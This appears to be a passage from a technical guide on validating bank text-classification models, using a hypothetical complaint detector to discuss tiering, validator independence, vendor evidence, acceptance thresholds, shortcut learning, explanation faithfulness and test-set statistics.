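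A bank should rate each use of a model separately, since the same generative model may draft internal emails and answer customers. McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* recommends this, as does Kalantzaki (2025) in a presentation on a validation team's standards. But separate ratings can hide a weakness that several uses share. In the slides for its *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), the PRA warned that uses of an identical technique can each have low materiality but together create a higher risk across portfolios. It had also seen inventories that rated AI models as low in complexity when the bank's own policy set a minimum of medium. The validator should therefore check the model owner's proposed rating before using it to decide how much validation work to do.

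### Choosing the validators

For a text model, competence means understanding both the model and the messages. A statistician may know how to test an encoder but not that "I'd like this looked into" counts as a complaint under the bank's policy. An experienced complaints handler would know this but may not know how to test the encoder, so the review usually needs both people. Objectivity requires that neither reviewer built the model or gains from its launch. They have standing if they can delay the launch or limit the model's use, even after the business has announced a launch date.

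Most banks put validators in a separate department. In ProSight's survey, 89% had model risk staff reporting to an independent control group such as risk management. A separate department protects reviewers from pressure by the developers' manager and lets them compare models from across the bank. However, the validators may know little about how complaints staff work, and every model in the bank goes into the same queue.

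An external reviewer can supply skills that the bank lacks and has no colleagues at the bank to protect. But the reviewer wants the next contract, needs time to learn how the bank defines a complaint, and has usually left by the time someone must insist that the bank fix the model. The bank therefore needs an employee who knows enough to question the report and has the authority to enforce its findings.

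Peer review, in which a developer checks a colleague's model, is fast and cheap, and the reviewer can read the code on the first day. It is also the least objective form of validation, because the two developers share habits and may review each other's work. It suits low-risk tools, such as a search function for internal policies. About 30% of the banks in ProSight's survey did not validate their lowest-risk models at all, so peer review would be an improvement at many banks.

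The Federal Reserve guidance says the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review rather than on organisational structure. This helps a small bank, which might get a better review from one capable person in another team than from a department that only fills in templates. The PRA is stricter and expects banks with approved internal capital models to keep separate reporting lines for the validators of all their models. Advisense's *FCG conclusions on the importance of an independent model validation* (2022) describes a graded approach to capital models in the EU, where smaller institutions use separate staff and larger ones use a separate unit.

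The US view is right that structure alone does not uncover errors, but structure does affect what happens to the errors reviewers find. A rigorous reviewer who reports to the developers' manager can be overruled every time. A bank that relies on a looser structure should therefore be able to name models that its reviewers delayed, restricted or stopped. Even in banks with separate departments, reviewers do not always have this power. Only 40% of ProSight's respondents said their institution would pause a top-tier model until a sufficiently severe finding was resolved.

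### Skills and backlogs

ProSight's respondents at banks of every size said their validation teams lacked the staff they needed. In McKinsey's survey of banks in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, validations had risen by more than 10% in a year, and about 80% of banks expected more models to need validation the following year. Only 18% had developed specific validation standards for generative AI, and 25% had dedicated teams for generative and agentic models. McKinsey sells advice on this subject, but the Bank of England (2026) heard similar accounts at its roundtables. It reported that a shortage of AI expertise was one possible reason for risk teams' caution, which may delay deployment.

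Some of the shortage comes from poor tiering. Risk.net's *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say* reports complaints that banks spend scarce resources validating models of limited importance. Moving the queue-sorting detector from tier 1 to tier 3 could free several weeks of a specialist's time to validate the customer chatbot.

If the validators can't finish before an urgent launch, the Federal Reserve guidance allows the bank to use the model before validation, with limits on the model or closer monitoring. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) advises banks to do this infrequently and to have a dated plan for finishing the validation. For the complaint detector, a sensible limit would be to have staff keep reading every message until the validation is complete.

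### What to ask the developers for

The validator should send one written request for evidence early, because some of it takes weeks to collect and the messages contain personal data that the validator needs permission to read. The PRA sets a useful standard for the documents, which is that an independent expert should be able to use them to understand the model and reproduce its results.

The validator first needs every version of the labelling instructions, with the dates on which they changed. If the bank decided halfway through the project to count a grumble about fees as a complaint, the earlier labels follow a different definition. The validator also needs each labeller's original answers, because the final labels do not show how often two people disagreed about the same message.

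Data lineage is the record of where the messages came from and what the developers did to them. If the developers took their examples of complaints from the bank's complaints log and treated all other messages as "other", every complaint that staff overlooked is mislabelled as "other", and the model learns to label similar messages the same way. Validators cannot detect this error from accuracy figures calculated with the same labels.

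The training history should list every version the developers tried, with its settings and results. If they tried 40 versions and chose the one with the best score on a single test set, part of that score is luck. For a prompted model, the equivalent is the prompt history, with the reason for each change. An instruction such as "treat sarcasm as a complaint" often points to a failure somebody noticed and tried to patch.

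Finally, the validator should ask for all the developers' tests, including those the model failed, and for a list of known failures from pilots, users and incident reports. An empty list usually means nobody looked for failures. Sudjianto and Zhang accept that developers may do some validation work early if independent reviewers examine it critically. The validator can reuse a well-built test, but should rerun it and read a sample of the cases.

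### When a vendor holds the evidence

Vendors commonly keep their code, data and methods confidential. Only 2% of ProSight's respondents said vendors describe the opaque parts of their models very well or extremely well, and 48% said that at most a tenth of their vendors provide evidence of independent validation. The bank can make up for some of this missing information.

| What the vendor withholds | Possible substitute | What the bank still does not know |
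|---|---|---|
| Training messages and labels | A sample of the bank's own messages, labelled by its complaints staff | Which kinds of message the vendor's data lacked |
| Code, weights and method | A simpler model that the bank trains and runs on the same messages | Why the vendor's model fails where it does |
| Detailed test results | A summary test report, or a validation shared by several client banks | How well the results carry over to its own customers |

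CRA suggests versions of the last two substitutes and notes that community banks have little leverage over a large provider. The sample of the bank's own messages is the most valuable of the three because it tests the model on the work the bank bought it for. But the sample covers only the kinds of message customers send now. A validator who doesn't know the design or training data has little basis for predicting how the model will handle new kinds, and should recommend a narrower permitted use or more frequent checks.

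A bank has the most leverage before it signs the contract. In ProSight's survey, 96% of respondents had not ended any vendor relationships over model risk deficiencies in three years, so a threat to leave later is not very credible. The contract should list the documents and test reports the bank will receive, allow the bank to run its own tests, and require the vendor to give notice when it changes the model.

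### Acceptance criteria

Sudjianto and Zhang recommend starting with what can go wrong for the business, deciding how to measure it and then setting a threshold of acceptable risk. Suppose a bank receives 40,000 complaints a year and can tolerate missing at most 4,000. Its complaint detector then needs a recall (the share of true complaints it catches) of at least 90%, which means catching at least 36,000. If staff have time to read 100,000 flagged messages a year, precision (the share of flagged messages that are complaints) must be at least 36%.

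A total of 4,000 misses would be hard to defend in the version that closes unflagged messages unread. Limiting misses to 800 would require a recall of 98%. If no available model reaches that, the bank should have people read the unflagged messages.

The criteria should also specify which messages the validator will test, whether the model must pass separately for each group of customers, what happens if it narrowly fails, and who may grant an exception. Before the final test, the developers should fix the score above which the model flags a message. Otherwise they can adjust it until the model passes. The PRA wants the board's risk appetite to include thresholds for acceptable performance and tolerance for errors, which give the validator a firmer basis for the criteria than the project team's preference.

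The validator should date the criteria and have the model's owner sign them before anyone sees the results. If the detector reaches 86% and nobody has written down a threshold, people will defend the result by saying that it beats the keyword list, that many of the missed complaints were borderline and that 85% is a common standard. All of this may be true, but the bank would have found equally good reasons to accept 82%. A bank may still approve a model that misses its target, but the file should record the exception, the reason for it and who accepted the extra missed complaints.

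### Tests and processes that plans leave out

A validator who relies only on the developers' tests will miss the cases the developers overlooked. Developers who thought of sarcasm will have added sarcastic examples to the training data as well as the tests, so the model passes. If they never thought of customers who write through a relative or a debt adviser, such messages are probably missing from both. The validator should draft some tests before reading the developers' tests, ask complaints staff which messages new colleagues get wrong, and keep some of the resulting tests secret from the developers until the final version of the model is ready.

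Validation plans also often leave out the process around the model. The PRA expects banks to verify inputs, system code and reports as well as the model's calculations. For the complaint detector, this means sending test messages through the real mailbox and following them until someone logs a complaint. The software may drop attachments or remove the earlier emails in a thread, and flagged messages may sit in a folder that nobody opens at weekends. A test on a clean file of messages would miss these faults. The heads of model risk at Oliver Wyman's meeting wanted monitoring to cover how well both the model and the people working with it perform, and the same reasoning applies before launch.

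Suppose the detector meets its target and flags 36,000 of the 40,000 complaints, but staff correctly log only 85% of the flagged ones. The bank then records 30,600 complaints and misses 9,400. Of those missed, 4,000 are due to the model and 5,400 to staff handling, so better staff training might help customers more than a better model.

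## Judging whether the design of a text model is sound

Once the developers have sent their evidence, the validator can examine the model's design, ideally in the order in which the developers made their choices, because an early mistake makes every later result hard to interpret.

### The design review in order

The review starts with the definition of the label. The validator asks whether a person could apply the definition by reading only the text the model receives. If the bank counts "Any news?" as a complaint when it follows an unanswered grievance from the week before, a model that receives one message at a time cannot classify it correctly. A label that records what staff did, such as forwarding a message to the complaints team, is also a sign of a defect, because complaints that staff overlooked are then labelled as if they were not complaints.

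Validators should next check where the messages came from and how the developers sampled them. The sample should resemble the messages the model will receive in use, and counting messages by month, channel and product will expose most gaps. Randomly splitting the sample into training and test messages will not expose them, as the PRA pointed out in its roundtable slides, because both parts come from the same unrepresentative sample. For banks that have no records of product or channel, *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a common alternative, which is to group texts automatically by similarity and sample from every group.

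Developers often add extra complaints to the training data so that the model has enough to learn from. This is sound, but it makes the scores overstate the probability of a complaint. If complaints make up 20% of the training messages and 4% of real ones, the odds of a complaint are 1 to 4 in training and 1 to 24 in use, so the model's odds are six times too high. A score of 50% then corresponds to a probability of about 14%. Developers who present the raw scores as probabilities have probably overlooked this.

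Labelling quality depends on whether different people applied the definition in the same way. The validator should measure their disagreement during the performance tests, but can already look for its causes in the design review. If one labeller marked 30% of the messages in a shared queue as complaints and another marked 12%, they probably understood the instructions differently. The validator should also check what the labellers saw on their screens. If the software highlighted words from the bank's old keyword list, the labels will favour the complaints that the list already caught.

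Preprocessing is everything the software does to a message before the model receives it. The validator can check it by reading the final text of about 50 messages beside the originals. Some cleaning scripts delete very common words, including "not". Privacy software may replace names and account numbers with a marker, and if complaints contain more of these details, the marker becomes a sign of a complaint. Truncation at BERT's limit of 512 tokens may also affect complaints more than other messages, because people with a grievance often write at length. The validator should therefore check what share of complaints, as well as of all messages, exceeds the limit. One remedy is to score overlapping sections of a long message and use the highest score, although this gives long messages more chances to cause a false alarm.

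Developers should choose the representation and model family based on the distinctions the task requires. A word-count model ignores "unaceptable" if the misspelling is not in its vocabulary, whereas an encoder splits the word into smaller pieces that are in its vocabulary. This is a good reason to prefer an encoder for messages that people type in a hurry on their phones. It is a bad sign if the developers never trained a simpler model, or cannot name a kind of message that the simpler model gets wrong.

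The validator then asks why the developers chose this pretrained component and whether they recorded its exact version. A high rank on a public leaderboard is a weak reason for choosing it. It is a more serious defect if the software downloads the latest version each time it starts, because then nobody knows which version the bank tested.

The results of fine-tuning depend partly on chance, because the new output layer starts with random weights and the training software shuffles the messages. The validator should ask the developers to repeat the training with perhaps five different random starts. If recall ranges from 84% to 92% across these runs, the submitted model may be the luckiest one, and the next retraining may do worse. The developers should also explain their settings. For a prompted model, Bhattacharyya and colleagues expect developers to justify the wording of the prompt and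 the settings that control how the model picks each token.

The last choice is the decision threshold, which should depend on how serious each kind of error is and how many messages staff can read. Suppose the bank considers a missed complaint 20 times as serious as a false alarm. It should then flag a message when its probability p of being a complaint satisfies 20p > 1 − p, which means p is above 1/21, or about 5%. With the enriched training data described above, this threshold corresponds to a raw score of about 23%. Many software packages set the threshold to 50% by default, so a 50% threshold usually means that nobody did this calculation.

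### Shortcut learning

Shortcut learning occurs when a model scores well by using a cue that merely accompanies the label. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) recounts how BERT models trained to separate favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones learned to largely ignore the other text in any review that contained a rating such as "3 out of 10".

Suppose that the hypothetical bank's customers can also write through a form on its website, which sends their text to the same mailbox as emails and adds the footer "Sent from the Help and Feedback page". Most people reach the form from the bank's page about complaints. In the training set, the footer appears on 900 of the 2,000 complaints and 160 of the 8,000 other messages. This means 85% of messages with the footer are complaints, and a model can learn this pattern far more easily than it can learn to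 recognise a polite grievance.

Held-out messages from the same months carry the same footer, so the test results look excellent. A later redesign of the website could put the footer on every form, causing many false alarms, or remove it, causing the model to miss complaints it used to catch. The footer is informative as long as the website stays the same, and a bank might reasonably decide to use the channel as an input. But the bank would then know about the dependence and could check the model before each redesign.

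Counting footers by label shows only that the cue is available to the model. To test whether the model uses it, the validator edits messages and scores them again. The removal test deletes the footer from complaints that have it. If the model flagged 200 of these complaints before the edit and flags only 130 after it, the other 70 flags depended on the footer. The transplant test adds the footer to routine messages that lack it. If the number of flags among 1,000 such messages rises from 15 to 210, adding the footer is enough to make the model flag many routine messages as complaints.

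The transplant test needs a control, because any added text might change the scores. The validator can add a neutral line of similar length to the same 1,000 messages and count the flags again. Scores are worth comparing as well as flags, because a furious complaint may stay above the threshold without its footer even though its score has dropped. If the tests confirm the shortcut, the developers can delete the footer during preprocessing, retrain the model and repeat both tests, because other traces of the form, such as its field headings, may still be in the text.

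*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates a search of this kind. A language model proposes surface patterns, each written as a rule that a computer can run on any text, and statistical tests keep the ones associated with a label. The researchers then test the classifier on texts that contain the pattern but have a different correct label, such as the 160 routine messages with the footer. If the classifier gives these texts the associated label unusually often, it may be using the pattern, or it may be reacting to something else, since customers who use the form could write differently from those who send emails. A language model therefore removes the pattern without changing the text's correct label, and the researchers measure how far the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

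They applied this to BERT and RoBERTa, a later encoder of similar design, on a task where the model decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Of ten patterns associated with a label, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. One pattern multiplied the odds of its label by ten in the data, but neither model relied on it. A strong association in the training data is therefore a reason to test the model, but it does not prove that the model has learned a shortcut. A result for one encoder also may not hold for another.

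On two sets of film reviews, the researchers used the edits to test for 13 patterns and found no reliance on any of them. They had expected this because the task measures words of praise or criticism. But the result may be little evidence of whether the model uses such words, since an edit that preserves the sentiment probably replaces one word of praise with another. The method also finds only patterns that someone can write as a rule, so it could catch a footer but might miss a difference in tone. Of the 100 edited texts that the researchers audited, 94 had kept their correct label, so a bank that uses the method should read a sample of the edits.

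### Interpretability methods for text

Removal and transplant tests require a candidate cause for the model's score. Interpretability methods could help identify one, because they estimate which parts of a message, or of the model itself, produced the score.

For a word-count regression the calculation is simple. The sum behind the score is

s = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

where xⱼ is the count of word j and βⱼ is its weight, so word j contributes exactly βⱼxⱼ. In the earlier example, "unacceptable" had a weight of 2.1. Each occurrence multiplies the odds of a complaint by e^2.1, or about 8, if the other counts stay the same. Weights are harder to interpret for words that usually appear together. If "direct" nearly always comes before "debit", the training can divide their joint weight between them almost arbitrarily, so the validator should add the two together.

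An encoder has no weight for each word. Developers instead use attribution methods, which divide the score of one message among its tokens. One family uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. For a message of n tokens, the Shapley value of token i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of tokens that excludes i, |S| is the number of tokens in S, and v(S) is the model's score when only those tokens are present. The result is how much token i raises the score on average, across all possible orders of adding the tokens.

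Suppose a message has only two tokens, "still" and "waiting", and the model gives a score of 0.05 to an empty message, 0.10 to "still", 0.30 to "waiting" and 0.75 to both. Adding "still" first raises the score by 0.05, and adding it second raises it by 0.45, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. The value for "waiting" is the average of 0.25 and 0.65, which is 0.45. The two values add up to 0.70, the difference in score between the full message and the empty one. A message of 100 tokens has about 10³⁰ subsets, so software such as SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) estimates the values from a sample.

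The formula does not specify how to treat an absent token, so software may delete it, replace it with a mask symbol or average over likely substitutes. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show that replacing absent features without regard to the rest gives different Shapley values from conditioning on the features that remain, unless all the features are independent, which words in a sentence never are. Deleting tokens also produces strings that no customer would write, and the model's scores for these may be a poor guide to its behaviour on real messages.

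Integrated gradients avoid subsets altogether. An encoder turns each token into a list of numbers, xᵢ. The method compares the message x with a baseline b, which stands for a message without content, and gives token i the value

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

Here f is the model's score, and the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ measures how fast the score changes when xᵢ changes slightly. The method averages this gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the message, usually at about 100 points, and multiplies the average by the change in xᵢ from baseline to message. The values for all tokens add up to f(x) − f(b). The developer must choose the baseline, which may consist of zeros, mask symbols or the padding symbols that fill short messages.

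Probing concerns what the model's internal representations contain. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property z from an internal list of numbers h, for example

p(z = 1) = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·h + c)))

with weights w and a constant c that the probe learns. A validator could train one to predict whether a message came through the web form after the developers removed the footer. If it succeeds, other traces of the form have reached the model. Part of the success may come from the probe itself, however. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposes training the same probe on a task with arbitrary answers, such as a random category for each word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the arbitrary one. A probe that scores 95% and 90% has a selectivity of only 5 points, which suggests that it could have memorised much of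 the answer.

Even a selective probe does not show that the model uses the property. In the experiments of *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes detected a property about equally well whether or not the model's task required it. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that ordinary probes also cannot compare the importance of two properties or separate properties that tend to occur together. For the web form, a probe can suggest where to look, but only the removal and transplant tests measure the effect on the score.

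Researchers have developed finer tools, with mixed results so far. Sparse autoencoders convert the model's internal numbers into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites a 2025 evaluation in which these features did not consistently beat simple linear methods on probing tasks. Other researchers trace circuits, the parts of a network that together produce a behaviour. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in that behaviour. These tools require access to the model's internals, which a bank that rents a model rarely has.

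### How faithful the explanations are

An explanation can seem reasonable to a reader (plausible) without reflecting how the model reached its output (faithful). *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) uses this distinction to assess legal text models. In a bank, a complaints manager who sees "unacceptable" highlighted will probably find the explanation convincing, even if most of the score came from the footer.

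To test faithfulness, researchers need a model whose reasons they already know. Bastings and colleagues created such models by training them on ordinary texts with inserted made-up tokens that determined the label. These models scored almost 100% on texts with the planted tokens, while models trained without them scored 50%, no better than guessing. The planted tokens must therefore have driven the predictions, and a faithful method should rank them first. The table gives the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted, for BERT on film reviews of about 200 tokens. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) hides random words in many copies of a text and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores.

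| Method | One planted token | Token that counts only if another is present | Order of two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| LIME with 3,000 altered copies | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.27 |

The simplest method, the size of the gradient, did best, but it did much worse on an older type of network, so the ranking does not hold for all models. Changing only the baseline made integrated gradients almost useless for finding a single planted token. A validator can repeat the procedure on the bank's own detector by training an extra copy with a planted token. If the developers' preferred method misses that token, it is unlikely to find a footer that nobody suspects.

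Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) report more discouraging results in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They tested three types of explanation on models verified to rely on misleading cues, and found the explanations ineffective at detecting this reliance when the user did not know the cue in advance. Attribution methods could also indicate reliance on a cue the model did not use. One of their cues was a blurred background, which is harder to notice than a line of text, so the results may be somewhat too pessimistic for footers.

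Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey describe a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median correlation between the methods' rankings was below 0.5. They also cite a proof that no attribution method can satisfy every one of a small set of reasonable properties. Agreement between two methods is reassuring only if they rest on different assumptions.

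In *Explainability in machine learning*, Cickovic and Serafino (2026), two members of the Bank of England's model review division, tested whether explanation methods rank features correctly by importance. They generated data with 50 features from a known linear rule, trained four kinds of model and applied four explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME, repeating this 500 times. The methods recovered the true order almost perfectly when the features were independent, but median agreement with that order typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8 when the features were mildly correlated, with a median correlation of about 0.20. Citing this research, the PRA told banks that such techniques are likely to mislead about which features matter.

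That conclusion is a little too strong, because the experiment compared the explanations with the rule that generated the data rather than with the behaviour of the trained models. A model can learn to use a correlated substitute for the true cause, and an explanation that correctly reported this would count as an error. The warning still applies to text, where words depend on one another far more than these features did. Cickovic and Serafino suggest reporting importance for groups of related features, which for a message would mean whole phrases or the entire footer. They also suggest examining how outputs respond to structured changes in the inputs, as the removal and transplant tests do.

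A more direct check is to change something inside a model and see whether the explanation predicted the effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports this test on 116 internal features. With a linear classifier, the correlation between SHAP's estimate of a feature's importance and the size of its actual effect was 0.26. For the direction of the effect, the correlation was −0.05. SHAP gave a rough idea of which features mattered but not whether they raised or lowered the score.

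Researchers also disagree about how to measure faithfulness. Two common measures use a rationale, a small set of words that supposedly explains the score. Sufficiency is the drop in the score when the model receives only those words, so a low value is good. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those words are deleted, so a high value is good. Suppose a message scores 0.90. The word "unacceptable" scores 0.88 by itself, and the message without it scores 0.80. The phrase "still waiting" scores 0.60 by itself, and the message without it scores 0.50. "Unacceptable" is the better rationale by sufficiency (0.02 against 0.30), but "still waiting" is better by comprehensiveness (0.40 against 0.10).

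Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between these two measures and between each of them and a third, infidelity. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in score that the attributions predict when the input varies and the actual change. They argue that the purpose of an explanation should determine which measure to use. They apply this to the notices in which US lenders must state their main reasons for refusing credit, and find that the setting justifies some choices but leaves others open. Comprehensiveness is the better choice for a validator looking for shortcuts, because the danger is that the cue will one day disappear.

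A generative model can also write out reasons for its answer, and these are usually the most plausible explanations. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as faithful only if it predicts what happens when someone intervenes on the model. It concludes that written reasoning fails this test because nothing ties the text to the computation. If a prompted model labels a message a complaint and cites the customer's tone, the validator should rewrite the message in a neutral tone and check whether the label changes.

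### Pretrained components of unknown origin

Bhattacharyya and colleagues call it "virtually impossible" to test the integrity of the data behind large pretrained models. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, reports that supervisors have drawn different conclusions from this problem. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a third-party model unfit for purpose if the firm does not fully understand it. Japan's Financial Services Agency accepts that validators may have to work with the best available information. Taken literally, the UAE rule would exclude almost every pretrained model. The Japanese approach is more workable, as long as the validator states what the available information does not cover.

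BERT is one of the easier models to assess because its developers disclosed that they trained it on books and Wikipedia. That text contains few messages from angry customers and nothing written after 2018, so a validator can predict where the model will be weak and test it there. Suppliers of large generative models usually disclose much less.

Some checks need no knowledge of the training data. The validator can run the bank's product names and its customers' slang through the tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens. If the tokeniser breaks a product name into single letters, the name probably appeared rarely or never in the training data. Published research on the component may describe its weaknesses. The validator can also test the model on private messages that customers wrote after the model's release, which cannot have been in its training data.

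Another useful check is to fine-tune two or three pretrained models on the same messages and compare their errors. In experiments by Ravuru and Srivastava, RoBERTa scored 74% and BERT 52% on a test designed to mislead models that rely on shared words. But in detecting toxic comments, RoBERTa's accuracy on the group of comments it handled worst was 56%, compared with 59% for BERT on its worst group. RoBERTa's more thorough pretraining helped with one shortcut but not the other, so a pretrained model's general reputation is a poor substitute for this comparison.

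None of these checks can establish what data the model was trained on, or rule out strange behaviour on a rare phrase that nobody tested. The validator can report that the fine-tuned detector met its criteria on English-language retail messages from a stated period, that the bank does not know what data the component was trained on, and that a new language or channel would require new tests.

### The objection that no theory exists

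Conceptual soundness originally meant that a model had a respectable theory behind it. No theory lets validators predict what fine-tuning will do to an encoder with 110 million weights, or specify what a sound complaint detector would look like inside. A sceptic could therefore argue that the design review adds nothing because validators will approve whatever scores well, and that banks should spend the time on more tests. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that, under existing guidelines, a model that is hard to explain tends to get a higher risk rating, which makes explanations more important for the models that lack them.

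A design review is still worthwhile, even though the sceptic is right about the theory, because some of the worst design defects do not lower the test score. The footer raises it, and so do labels that copy staff habits if the test labels contain the same mistakes. Both models would also pass further tests on similar data. A validator finds these defects by reading the labelling instructions, the final text of the messages and the record of how the developers collected the messages.

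Developers can also justify a design choice without a theory of the whole model. The detector has to catch grievances that depend on word order and context, which is a reason to use an encoder. Repeated training runs are evidence that the result does not depend on luck. The Federal Reserve guidance allows for such arguments, since it calls for critical analysis of "both the quality and extent of developmental evidence".

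The earlier comparison with a word-count regression supplies most of the remaining justification. Suppose staff can read 100,000 flagged messages. Within that limit, the regression catches 31,000 of the 40,000 complaints and the encoder catches 36,500. Catching 5,500 more complaints is a good reason to accept a model that is harder to explain. If the regression caught 36,200, the bank should probably use it instead. The PRA similarly told banks that simpler techniques may be more appropriate when the performance gain is limited.

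Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that developers justify a complex model by showing how much it improves on simpler ones across scenarios with substantially different inputs. They would let banks use some models that fall short of explainability standards if performance is clearly and significantly better, the shortfall is limited, and the bank has safeguards such as frequent repeatability tests, human oversight and automatic cut-offs. This trade-off is reasonable for a complaint detector, because staff read what it flags and the bank can measure what it misses by sampling the text it does not flag.

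The objection still partly holds when conditions change. Unlike a credit model, a complaint detector has no economic reasoning to suggest that its patterns will continue to hold. A detector tested on complaints about fees may not recognise complaints about a new product, so the validator should require a new review before the bank uses it for that product.

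## Measuring performance on held-out text and using benchmarks

Outcomes analysis follows the design review. The validator runs the finished model on held-out data, meaning labelled messages that the developers did not use, and counts the errors. Most of the work goes into choosing the right messages and labelling them correctly.

### Building a fair test set

The Federal Reserve guidance gives out-of-sample testing (on data the developers held back) and out-of-time testing (on data from another period) as examples of model testing. Its predecessor SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), similarly described back-testing as a comparison of forecasts with outcomes from a period the developers had not used. A later period is the better test for text because the bank will use the model only on messages that customers write after its training. If the developers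 trained the complaint detector on messages from January to June, the validator might draw the test sample from September and October. The two-month gap keeps most email threads from spanning both sets.

The validator should also separate the two sets by customer. Someone with an unresolved problem may write five times in similar words, so a model trained on the first four messages has an unfair advantage on the fifth. Excluding every customer in the training data from the test set makes the test slightly harder than real use, where returning customers also write to the bank. One compromise is to report recall separately for new and returning customers.

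Different customers can also send almost identical text, for example when a claims company gives them a template letter. To find these near-duplicates, software converts each message into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and calculates the cosine similarity of each pair of lists. The similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the messages have little in common. The validator can choose a cut-off, read some pairs near it to check that it is sensible, and then remove test messages whose similarity to a training message is above it.

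Labellers should not see the model's score or what staff did with the message. A labeller who sees a score of 0.03 will tend to agree that the message is routine, which hides the complaints that the model missed. Two people should label each message separately, and a senior complaints handler, who also can't see the score, should settle their disagreements. At 30 seconds a message, labelling 10,000 messages twice takes about 170 hours.

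### Labeller agreement and label errors

When complaints are rare, the share of messages on which two labellers agree is a misleading measure of quality. Suppose two people label the same 1,000 messages. One marks 50 as complaints and the other marks 40, and 30 messages are on both lists. They also agree that 940 messages are routine, so their labels match 97% of the time. But two people who marked 5% and 4% of the messages at random would match about 91% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

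κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, pₑ = 0.05 × 0.04 + 0.95 × 0.96 = 0.914, so κ = (0.970 − 0.914) / (1 − 0.914), or about 0.65. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Any cut-off for an acceptable kappa is somewhat arbitrary, so the validator learns more from reading the disagreements. The two labellers agreed on only half of the 60 messages that at least one of them called a complaint, so the bank should probably clarify its definition before testing the model.

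Published datasets contain wrong labels too. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across the test sets of ten widely used datasets. According to *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025), an error rate above 20% probably comes from faulty instructions rather than careless labellers. A bank with an error rate that high should rewrite its instructions and relabel the messages.

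A model can help to find wrong labels. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested models on questions about company reports, reviewed every answer that the scoring system marked as wrong, and corrected the reference answer where it was at fault. This takes little work, but it corrects only the label errors that lowered a model's score, so it tends to raise scores. A bank that does the same should also review a random sample of messages on which the model and the label agree.

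### The complaint detector's results

Suppose the sample from September and October contains 10,000 messages, of which 400 are complaints, and the detector produces these results.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 368 | 32 | 400 |
| Other messages | 200 | 9,400 | 9,600 |
| Total | 568 | 9,432 | 10,000 |

Recall is 368/400, or 92%, and precision is 368/568, or 64.8%. Accuracy, the share of all messages that the model classifies correctly, is 97.7%. A model that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 96% and miss every complaint, so validators should give little weight to accuracy when one class is rare.

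Precision depends on how common complaints are in the sample. If the developers had tested the same model on 2,000 complaints and 8,000 other messages, it would have caught about 1,840 complaints and raised about 167 false alarms, for a precision of 92%. Precision would be higher because the sample had far fewer routine messages for each complaint, not because the model was better. A validator given a precision figure should always ask what share of the test messages were complaints.

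In a year with 40,000 complaints, a detector with 92% recall would miss about 3,200. Staff would read about 56,800 flagged messages, including 20,000 false alarms. The earlier acceptance criteria allowed at most 4,000 misses and required a precision of at least 36%, so the detector seems to pass comfortably.

However, 92% is an estimate from only 400 complaints, and another sample would give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate:

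[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z·√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p̂ = 0.92 and n = 400, the interval runs from about 88.9% to 94.3%, which corresponds to between about 2,300 and 4,400 missed complaints a year. The detector could therefore be missing more than the limit of 4,000. If recall stayed at 92%, the validator would need about 865 complaints to bring the lower end of the interval up to 90%, which means labelling a random sample of about 21,600 messages. The acceptance criteria should specify whether the estimate or the lower end of the interval must reach the target.

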